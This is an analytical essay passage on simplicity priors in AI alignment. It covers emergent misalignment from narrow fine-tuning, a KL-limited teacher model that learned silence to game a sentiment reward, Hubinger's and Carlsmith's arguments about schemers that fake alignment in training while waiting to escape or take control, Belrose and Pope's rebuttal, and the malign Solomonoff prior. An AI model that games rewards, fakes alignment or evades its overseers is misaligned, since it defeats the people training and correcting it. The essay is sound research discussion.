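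These counterexamples show that no penalty on the list guarantees an honest reporter, but training might still produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient training would find. They look for any conceivable predictor that would defeat a proposal, however unlikely that predictor is. Forecasting the outcome for a particular system requires knowing how hard its internal calculations are to translate.

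The tie also breaks if people sometimes mislabel the training cases, because the simulator copies their mistakes and the translator doesn't. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and the translator gives each of its answers a probability of 99.9%. The translator then loses more than 1,100 bits in total, while a perfect simulator loses almost nothing, so the simulator could be favored even if it is much longer.

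*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes a more direct approach that uses probes, which are classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). The aim is to find patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false.

### Staying close to an imitator

A language model trained only to predict human text, called a base model, imitates people. Developers often train it further with reinforcement learning to earn a higher reward, while limiting how far it may move from the base model. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the new model ever does something to which the base model gives zero probability. We might hope that limiting the KL divergence prevents the model from doing harmful things that people would never do.

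*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why that hope can fail. One problem is that the divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitation is excellent, with an extra loss of only 0.0014 bits. But a new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

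Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator ξ with Solomonoff's prior. It has watched people act for a long time and now has to predict what they would do next. Let U be a utility function, which scores whole histories, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For any value v below the highest expected utility achievable from this point, as calculated with ξ, there is a policy π whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

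KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2,

where h is the history so far and K is description length. The constant d covers the code that combines these pieces. With base-2 logarithms the divisor is 1, so the limit is just the sum of the lengths in bits. It covers all the actions in the rest of the agent's life, whatever the agent observes.

The proof uses dominance again. Each hypothesis ν about how the people behave has a longer counterpart ν′ that agrees with ν until E happens and then switches to the policy π. The extra code describes the event, the utility function and the search for a high-scoring policy. If this code takes Δ bits, ν′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. Data from before E doesn't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

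Unlike the informal argument, this one doesn't require the rival rule to be shorter. Suppose E is the start of the year 2030 and Δ is 200 bits. Without reinforcement learning, the imitator would switch with a probability of about 2^(−200), which in practice means never. But reinforcement learning can pick out the switch because switching earns more reward, and making the switch certain adds only about 200 bits of divergence. Even a limit of 0.01 bits per word allows 1,000 bits over 100,000 words.

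Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal, against their operators' wishes. "Add up the rewards" is a very short utility function. More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

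The proof doesn't carry over directly to bounded Solomonoff induction, because ν′ has to run the mixture ξ to find its policy, and no program within the limits has time to do that. A behavior that needs no planning, such as staying silent, would still fit within the limits.

Silence appeared in their experiment. They used the language model Mixtral to play both a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. The teacher's total divergence budget for each conversation was either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

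With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent like this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original base model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

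A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers are silent like this less often, but they didn't measure it. They also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that reward-maximizing policies have short descriptions. It does support the claim that an imitator is slow to rule out simple behavior, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this.

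One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis with enough posterior weight. If one of these hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, staying close to the imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version.

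### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and others found a case in which a model generalized far more broadly than its training data seemed to call for. They took a language model that already behaved well and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

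We can treat "write insecure code" as a narrow rule and "behave badly in general" as a broad one. Both fit the fine-tuning data, so the informal argument would explain the result by saying that the broad rule is simpler. But few people predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey before publication in which experts found it highly unexpected.

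In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Anna Soligo and Edward Turner compare the two solutions. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned, even with only a sixth of the data bad. They kept the misalignment narrow by penalizing any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

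With examples of both solutions, they could compare them on three measures:

- The general solution had a lower loss on the medical training data, even after they rescaled each solution to its best size.
- It reached a given loss with a smaller parameter norm, measured on the parameters that fine-tuning added.
- Its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to those parameters.

Once the penalty was removed, further training made the narrow model broadly misaligned. These results held for three fine-tuning methods, ranging from a single added vector to a larger set of adjustable parameters.

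The smaller norm and the tolerance to noise both fit the idea that the general solution is simpler. Soligo and Turner measured only the loss on training data, so their noise test is closer to singular learning theory than to Bushnaq's error bound.

The difference in loss conflicts with the informal argument, because it means that the two solutions that were found didn't fit the data equally well. One explanation suggested in the discussion below the post is that the narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and its rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. Suppose the general solution gives each bad answer a probability of 0.8. The narrow one gives it 0.9 when it recognizes a medical question, but it misses one question in 20 and then gives the bad answer only 0.01. The average loss is 0.32 bits per answer for the general solution and 0.48 for the narrow one. A commenter replied that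 language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it isn't clear why they would make such mistakes.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models with lower training loss were usually more broadly misaligned. They also tried different step-size schedules, hoping to reach a different solution, but none gave clearly better behavior at a similar or lower loss. This result agrees with Soligo and Turner's finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach, although it comes from one model and one dataset of risky financial advice.

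Other results suggest that "behave badly in general" isn't a single rule. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions associated with misalignment from models' activations. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%.

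The narrow solutions can also be broader than they look. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Jan Dubiński and others in which adding harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

### What the model already represents

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, makes these comparisons very different from ones that start with random parameters. Fine-tuning starts with a network that already represents many concepts, so the complexity of a new rule depends on how much it adds to them. Pretraining therefore acts like a choice of machine, or like the extra tape of background information that Ebtekar and colleagues use.

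Suppose that in a language with no concept of malice, "be malicious on every subject" takes 50,000 bits to specify and "give harmful medical advice" takes 20,000. In a pretrained model that already represents malice, the broad rule might take only 20 bits, enough to point to that concept. The narrow rule would need the same pointer plus a condition limiting it to medicine, for perhaps 35 bits in total. The narrow rule would then be 15 bits longer than the broad one, instead of 30,000 bits shorter. The limit Bushnaq proved on the effect of changing machines applies to total error, so it doesn't prevent such a reversal.

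Nadaf looked for such a representation before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same text under two prompts, one attributing it to a reckless speaker and the other to a cautious one. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. When these directions were removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning, 0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

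This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the model already represented. But it comes from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the directions might not come from pretraining. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment didn't produce a purely narrow solution.

Earlier training also changes which generalizations a model makes most readily. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), transformers trained on artificial data generalized from the examples in a prompt almost entirely by resemblance. A pretrained language model more often generalized by a rule, and larger models did so more. Training a transformer first on a task with explicit rules had a similar effect.

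The form of the data matters too, even when the content stays the same. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

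### Forecasts made before training

The comparison with a universal machine makes it easy to explain emergent misalignment after the fact, whichever rule the model learns. We can say that pretraining made the broad rule easy to represent, or that it did the same for the condition that limits the narrow rule. To make a prediction, someone has to measure how easy each rule is to represent without knowing which one the model learned.

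*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tests transformers on sequences from two kinds of source, one clearly simpler than the other. In the simpler kind, the next symbol depends only on the last symbol, and in the other it depends on the last few. The first kind is a special case of the second, so data from a simple source fit both. Transformers trained on a mixture of the two favor the simpler explanation when it is enough to explain the data. This supports the argument for rules that a network infers from a prompt, but the training data already included both kinds of source.

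The forecasts of fine-tuned language models' behavior that have had some success use measurements other than description length. Li and colleagues ran the original model on 822 test prompts and on the harmful training data, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average activations on the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering.

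That number makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. They first averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also chose which network layer to report after seeing the results, picking the one with the strongest correlation, although many other layers also showed the pattern. Distance also didn't predict what happened when they reworded a prompt or added a few random symbols.

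Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless a model's answers to individual questions would be afterward. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions held out from the fit. *Knowingly Wrong* mentions another proposal, to compare a dataset with directions for traits such as malice and flag suspicious data before training.

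Nadaf's forecast measured how much the first step of fine-tuning would raise the probability of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. It correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes seen up to 375 steps later, but most of this correlation reflected which questions were easy to shift by any training. The forecast also predicted slightly more misalignment from training on insecure code than from training on the same code with an educational purpose. But the models' written answers were misaligned more often after training on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than after training on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

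Nadaf found that a model's loss curved normally in the direction of a bad persona, and about seven times as steeply as in a random set of directions. This contradicts a prediction based on a kind of simplicity. If the model can easily shift toward the persona, we might expect its loss to stay almost flat in that direction, as it does along the many equivalent settings in singular learning theory.

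Soligo and Turner's method could test the informal argument more fairly. Researchers could pick a new pair of rules and train one copy of a model on each, using extra data on which the rules disagree. They would then compare the sizes of the two parameter changes and publish a prediction before training fresh copies, from several random seeds, on data that fit both rules equally well.

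## The argument that simplicity favours scheming

Soligo and Turner's method needs inputs on which two rules visibly disagree. Some alignment researchers worry about scheming, where such inputs would be hard to find. A model is scheming if it behaves well in training as a means to aims its designers did not intend. A capable schemer would behave well on any test it recognized, so its behavior in training could match that of a model with the intended aim. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, concludes that whether training produces the schemer or the intended model then depends on the learner's biases, which he expects to favor the schemer.

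### Many aims that lead to the same behavior

Hubinger imagines a training process so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands what its trainers want can succeed. Such a model would probably also understand that it is in training and that training changes models that perform badly. Suppose its aim is to collect as many gold coins as possible over the long run. Its best plan may be to do what the trainers want for now, so that training doesn't change its aim and it can collect coins later. The same plan would work for a model that aimed to collect stamps or paperclips.

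This step also requires that performing well prevents training from changing the model's long-term aim, and that the model expects a later opportunity to pursue that aim. If either condition fails, most long-term aims give a model no reason to please its trainers.

Hubinger uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris to show that the intended aim is only a small share of the possible ones. Imagine a god who wants people to follow the Bible. Some people might follow it because they have exactly the god's values. Others might want to do whatever the Bible tells them, and study it to find out what that is. A third group might care about something else and follow the Bible only to stay out of hell, as in Pascal's wager. Hubinger thinks there is essentially one way to have the god's values, several ways to be devoted to the text, and a huge number of ways to belong to the third group, because its members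 can care about anything.

However many possible schemers there are, scheming is likely only if the learner gives them enough weight. Hubinger argues that a preference for simplicity could do this. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Every successful model needs roughly the same knowledge and procedure, so he compares only the lengths of the goals' descriptions. The intended goal takes more bits to describe if the trainers' wishes are more complicated, whereas a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the trainers want. If their wishes are complicated enough, the schemer has the shorter description, and a learner that favors short descriptions will select it.

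Hubinger doesn't claim that real models have three separate parts. He is less worried about language models trained only to predict text, because prediction may be a simple enough goal for training to instill directly. The goal of further training to earn people's approval is more complicated.

### A count in bits

We can turn this argument into arithmetic with the fixed-length programs of the bounded scheme. Suppose every successful program begins with the same instructions for knowledge and planning, followed by a slot whose bits set the aim. Assume that one in eight ways of filling the slot gives a long-term aim that leads to scheming, and that the intended aim fixes A bits of the slot. A schemer may also need e bits of extra instructions. The total weight of all schemers then exceeds the weight of the intended program by a factor of 2^(A − 3 − e), so

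schemers' lead in bits = A − 3 − e.

The 3 is there because one in eight is 2^(−3). The table gives the lead under five assumptions, all with invented numbers.

| Assumption | A | e | Schemers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program writes out the intended aim in full | 1,000 | 0 | 997 bits |
| It points to a concept it already has | 50 | 0 | 47 bits |
| Scheming needs some instructions of its own | 50 | 30 | 17 bits |
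| Those instructions are as long as the pointer | 50 | 50 | −3 bits |
| Training makes the intended aim easy to point to | 20 | 30 | −13 bits |

With a lead of 47 bits, the schemers together have about 140 trillion times the weight of the intended program, while with a lead of −3 bits, the intended program has eight times the weight of all the schemers. If only one aim in a million led to scheming, instead of one in eight, each lead would fall by about 17 bits. Storing the intended aim as a pointer instead of writing it out lowers the lead by 950 bits. So the number of scheming aims, which gives the argument its intuitive force, matters less here than how the model stores the intended aim.

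In "Simplicity arguments for scheming", a section of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains why the pointer is the better assumption. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to fake good behavior, so it can't become simpler by leaving those concepts out. Even if it could leave one out, the saving would be modest. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. The relevant quantity is the extra description needed to make an existing concept into an aim.

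Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler aim. A model with 2^50 concepts, or about a quadrillion, could give each one a 50-bit label. If the intended aim has a label of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He considers this a very small advantage.

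Whether scheming's simplicity advantage is small depends on why training favors simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free to improve the model's score in other ways. Saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would then hardly matter. But in a Bayesian mixture, a 50-bit advantage multiplies scheming's relative weight by about a quadrillion, regardless of how large the programs are.

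Carlsmith also questions whether the models differ only in their aims. A schemer has to reason about why good performance serves its aim and when to stop cooperating, which might require extra parameters. It must then locate what the trainers want within its knowledge of the world. If that takes a pointer as long as the one in the aligned model, the schemer's advantage disappears, as in the fourth row of the table.

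Hubinger answers that a schemer can work out what the trainers want while it runs, using the planning ability that every successful model needs, so its parameters don't have to specify what they want. But an aligned model could do the same if its goal were to find out what the trainers want and do it. Hubinger considers this case, which is devotion to the text in his analogy, and thinks the model's pointer to what the trainers want would be hard to get exactly right. "Whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" are different targets, and training would penalize a model for pursuing the wrong one. Nobody has measured the length of such a pointer in a real model.

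The argument also implies that schemers would have whichever long-term aims are simplest. Carlsmith notes that if training finds the shortest description regardless of how it gets there, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, provided that this was the simplest long-term aim. He is skeptical, because it seems more natural for the model to acquire an aim related to coins. But if aims that come up often in training are easier to adopt, the intended aim probably becomes easier to adopt too, as in the last row.

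The table compares only two kinds of model. Carlsmith adds others, such as a model whose only aim is a high reward on its current task. This model would also score well in training, and its aim might be fairly simple. A schemer could therefore have far more weight than a model with the intended aim and still be an unlikely result.

Hubinger says the size of the gap is unknown. If it is 10 bits, he thinks a modest change to training, such as combining several models, might close it. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different method.

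### The cost of working out how to appear aligned

Running time favors the aligned model, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. As Carlsmith describes it, a schemer has to work back from its long-term aim to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and check often enough whether it is time to escape or take control. A model with the intended aim can start on the task directly.

A speed prior quantifies this penalty. In the version by Filan and colleagues that divides a program's weight by its running time, each doubling of the time adds a one-bit penalty. If scheming doubled the running time, the schemer's 47-bit lead in the table would fall to 46 bits. To cancel a lead of just 17 bits, the schemer would have to run about 130,000 times as long as the aligned program. A strict time limit could have a larger effect, but only if the aligned program finished within it and the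 schemer did not.

Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed counts against schemers, but he doubts that developers could exploit this because he expects a strong preference for speed to make models generalize badly. He cites a graph comparing language models of different sizes trained to translate, in which models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data and larger models did better. He concludes that real data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior.

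The graph is weak evidence for that conclusion. A larger network has more parameters and also uses more computation, so changing its size doesn't separate the effect of a penalty on running time from the effect of a penalty on the number of parameters. The graph does show that choosing the smallest network that fits the data can be a poor way to get good predictions.

Developers could instead penalize the average amount of reasoning across inputs, for example by rewarding a model for writing fewer intermediate steps. Hubinger thinks this would discourage scheming on easy inputs, where a direct answer is quickest. On inputs that need long reasoning anyway, a few more steps would add little.

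Description length and running time are harder to separate in a network of fixed depth than in a program. Without loops, the network may need separate parameters for each step, so extra reasoning about how to appear aligned could increase the schemer's description length as well as its running time. This would increase e in the table and work against scheming. The effect should be weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning.

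### Would the same count rule out generalization?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same kind of counting predicts that trained networks will fail on new data, which is known to be false. There are "more" networks that only memorize their training data than networks that learn a general pattern, because a network that only memorizes can give any answers on new inputs.

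They work this out for the addition of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions assign a sum to every pair. A training set of 992 problems rules out only some of these. Nearly all the functions that remain do very badly on other problems, yet trained networks do learn to add.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks got nearly every training example right but less than 53% of the test examples, where random guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test examples, even though many of the bad solutions lay close by in parameter space. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not choose anything like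 evenly among the functions that fit. They also reject the principle of giving every possibility equal probability, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs rather than functions. His example was a learner that can either fit a straight line to some points or memorize each point. Only one function is the straight line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because adding irrelevant bits to the shortest such program gives another one that computes the same line. Counting programs therefore favors the line.

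The addition example shows how much the two counts can differ. Suppose all programs have 20,000 bits, and adding any two numbers takes 200 of them. The other 19,800 are free, so 2^19,800 programs add correctly, and they all compute the same function. A program that memorizes the training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each one, or 14,200 bits in total, plus whatever it needs to record which problem each answer belongs to. Any given way of storing the answers leaves at most about 5,800 free bits, which can produce up to 2^5,800 different functions, all but a few of them useless on new problems. So there are far more memorizing functions than adding functions, but about 2^14,000 times as many adding programs as memorizing programs.

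Hubinger's reply therefore shows that the comparison with memorization fails, but it doesn't establish that scheming programs outnumber aligned ones. A memorizer needs so many bits because it lacks the general method, whereas a schemer has all the skills of an aligned model and uses them for another purpose. Which type is more numerous then depends on the few bits in which schemers and aligned models differ, and the table shows that it can be either one under plausible assumptions.

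In the discussion, Belrose made the related point that we can at least see why someone might think there are more schemers if we count functions, but if we count parameter settings, the same statement becomes an empirical claim that could easily be false. No experiment has tested this claim, and Hubinger acknowledged that he had made many assumptions in his argument that could be wrong.

The successes of ordinary training don't settle the question in Belrose and Pope's favour either. They are strong evidence against arguments that count functions, but much weaker evidence about which aim a capable model would have. The test images in Goldstein's experiment resembled the training images, and models with any of the candidate aims, scheming or aligned, would give the same answers on such a test.

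Carlsmith doesn't rely on the exact count. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he separates arguments that start from uncertainty about training's biases from arguments that training has a particular bias that favors schemers, such as a bias toward simplicity. He prefers the first kind, and argues that because a model could become a schemer in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope answer that people once made the same argument about memorization and were wrong.

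That reply shows how such an argument can fail, but in the case of memorization, researchers could measure performance on new data and see that training had avoided the problem. They have no comparable measurement for hidden aims in highly capable models. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that the inference from a large number of bad goals to a bad outcome holds only without a good reason to expect training to select strongly. The conclusion therefore depends on what training selects, which counting alone can't determine.

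### Programs of a fixed size

Belrose and Hubinger also disagreed about whether priors over programs are relevant to networks. Belrose objected that deep learning searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, not over programs or circuits of varying lengths. She therefore considered Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors (which favor rules that small circuits can compute) inapplicable. When Hubinger answered that adapting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size was trivially easy, and that he usually did so, Belrose asked for an example.

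In Bushnaq's bounded scheme, published the following year, all programs have the same length and time limit, but short rules still get more weight because they leave more bits free. Fixing the size and time limit therefore doesn't remove the preference for simplicity, so Belrose's objection fails as she stated it.

The same mechanism connects the two versions of the argument for scheming. In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, one commenter described a program whose text stops at "The goal is" and that takes whatever bits come next as its goal. This unfinished text is a short specification of a planner with an arbitrary goal. It also defines a large class of programs, one for each way of filling in the bits. Counting programs and measuring their length are therefore two ways of doing the same calculation, as in the table.

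The commenter's example also makes it easier to see the assumption that the planner works equally well with almost any aim in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a planner. Keeping the aim separate from the rest of the network is inefficient, because the network then has to retain knowledge and methods that are useless for its actual task. Training the whole network for a particular task usually works better, so its methods will tend to suit that task. If they do, changing the aim means changing much of the network, and an arbitrary long-term aim may take many more bits to specify than it would if it only had to fill a slot.

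This objection is stronger for a network trained on one narrow task than for a model that must follow whatever instructions people give it, because the instruction-following model needs planning methods that work for many goals. But being able to pursue a goal when asked is different from having a permanent aim of one's own, and the table's assumption of a shared planner covers only the ability.

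### The network's own weighting and the path of training

Part of Belrose's objection still holds, because a network of fixed size doesn't have to weigh rules the way a universal machine does. In the bounded scheme, the machine determines which bits are free. In a network, that depends on the design and on how engineers choose the starting parameters. Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, and only one favored simple functions strongly enough to learn them well.

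Hubinger accepts much of this. He told Belrose that Solomonoff induction is obviously wrong in many ways as a description of deep learning. He told another commenter that he would be happy to count actual parameter settings, but didn't think researchers understood them well enough. Belrose suggested using Gaussian processes, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did, and said she had never seen a counting argument for scheming based on them. Hubinger liked the idea, but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level mathematics with something like deception. Without that connection, the argument has to rely on the prior weights Solomonoff induction assigns to programs, and a gap of a few tens of bits between programs may not hold for neural networks.

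Belrose and Pope think two features of neural networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

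Both points concern biases that researchers can study in real networks, an advantage over arguments about abstract programs. But neither bias is absolute. A model can partly overcome the first by writing out intermediate steps, which lets it carry out a longer chain of reasoning than its layers alone allow. Despite the second, the models that Dubiński and others fine-tuned learned misbehavior that depended on a cue in the prompt, though this doesn't show that they had a hidden plan.

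The path of training can matter even if we know all the starting weights. Training could fail to reach a scheming solution that is 47 bits shorter than an aligned one, just as it failed to reach the short parity solution in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. It could also fail to reach an aligned solution that is shorter than every scheming one.

Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case where the path training takes matters. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended aim, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. Later, its understanding of what the trainers want becomes more accurate than these substitutes. Training could correct each substitute or replace them all with a pointer to the trainers' wishes, but Hubinger thinks either would take many small steps, while extending a substitute into the future might take only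 one. A model that wants coins forever and knows it is in training has a reason to do everything the trainers want.

This argument predicts aims related to training, which is more believable than a sudden desire for hydrogen. But it depends on whether each small change improves performance, and on whether a model learns about its own training before its aims are accurate, rather than on description length. Hubinger says that if training gets the aims right first, turning the model into a schemer brings no improvement, so training would not favour it.

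Some evidence suggests that training can correct such substitutes with only a few changed examples. In a 2023 study by Langosco and others, discussed in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a game-playing network learned to go right instead of to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a few percent of the training games fixed the problem. The network did not learn a strange rule that fit the altered games and failed elsewhere, though it could have. But it was far too simple to understand that it was in training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that does understand this and therefore has a reason to behave well whatever its long-term aim.

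The emergent misalignment experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on how much complexity a model adds by adopting an aim. Nadaf's results suggest that fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly through directions it already has, which supports Carlsmith's view that a model can adopt an existing concept without representing it again. The misbehavior was also related to the training data, as a theory based on the training path would predict. However, those models misbehaved openly and were rewarded for it in training, so the experiments don't test the first premise of the argument for scheming, that a model with an unintended aim would behave well in training to protect that aim.

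## Could the ideal predictor itself be led astray by agents?

A schemer is a product of training, so better training might avoid it. Solomonoff induction involves no training, but it includes every program, and some programs contain agents with their own aims. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that such agents might control some of the ideal predictor's most important predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument with examples. Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument, and he explains why he now partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025).

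### How a simulated world could make predictions

Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a very short program can simulate an entire world for as long as necessary. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbors are live. Its rules fit into a few bytes of code, but they can produce very complicated patterns. Christiano's argument continues from there:

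1. In some of these worlds, intelligent life evolves and eventually spreads almost everywhere.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics has a short description. They realize that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction gives some weight to programs that simulate their world and print a part of it.
3. They work out which parts a short program would be most likely to print, such as one particular cell sampled at regular intervals.
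4. They simulate other worlds in which someone relies on Solomonoff induction for an important decision, and find out what data the predictor there has seen.
5. They reproduce those data in the parts of their own world that short programs are likely to print. Programs that print those parts then predict correctly and keep their weight.
6. When a decision they care about comes up, they write whatever bit serves their aims.

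The decision might be which program to write and run next. The inhabitants could then get someone in another world to build a program that works for them. Christiano and Xu call the prior "malign" because of this possibility.

### Counting the bits

The inhabitants matter only if the programs that simulate them have enough weight compared with programs that predict the same data directly. A direct program might simulate our universe and read off the data from one particular camera. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify where in the universe that camera is.

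A program that goes through another world looks longer, since it must describe that world as well, and the world's inhabitants must still choose our camera. But they choose from a much smaller set, because they are interested only in data that someone uses to make decisions. This excludes data from the inside of a star, for example.

We can write this as a comparison in bits. Suppose the direct program takes B bits. Let q be the share of the direct programs' total weight that belongs to data streams behind important decisions made with Solomonoff induction. If the inhabitants choose only among those streams, in proportion to weight, then choosing ours takes B − log2(1/q) bits. Let W be the number of bits needed to specify their world, the place where the program reads its output, and their decision to take part. Then

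agents' lead in bits = log2(1/q) − W.

Xu guesses W using the Game of Life. He allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for where to read, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. If only one such civilization in a thousand tried to influence predictions, that would add 10 bits. The agents would then lead if q were below 2^(−138).

Xu thinks q is far smaller than that. He estimates that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is making an important decision with this particular version of the prior, which would put the agents millions of bits ahead. However, a megabyte of raw information may compress to much less, and he breaks down only a small part of it. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a universal machine that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important.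 Those two factors save 30 to 40 bits, which alone would leave the agents about 100 bits behind.

Even a very small q might not favor the agents, because a program could restrict itself to important decisions without simulating anybody. It would get the same saving and have no aims to betray us for. A critic of Christiano's argument estimated the cost of each route:

| What the program has to specify | Best guess, in bits | Range |
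|---|---|---|
| A world in which intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output that starts only after that | 18 | 10–30 |
| Inhabitants who guess correctly where the program reads | 40 | 18–150 |
| Their decision to copy the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| Their decision to mislead the predictor in the end | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** | |
| **The same restriction written directly into the program** | **30** | **18–100** |

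On these guesses the harmless program leads by 66 bits, although the ranges are wide enough to reverse the order. Christiano replied that a short program could search many worlds for whatever signal their inhabitants find easiest to build, and that such a signal should be easier to specify than an important decision. Neither derived the numbers from anything. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that verbal arguments can't establish how many worlds of agents there are for each person who uses the prior, and nobody has since produced a count that both sides accept.

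### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth first thought that a good predictor would take the possibility of living in a simulation exactly as seriously as it deserved, so this would not count as an attack. He now thinks Solomonoff induction errs because it has no built-in expectation that its data come from a sensor attached to something that makes predictions, and so must use bits to explain this fact. People already know it, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of our universe. The hypothesis of a simulated civilization explains the fact in few bits, because the civilization cares only about decision-makers.

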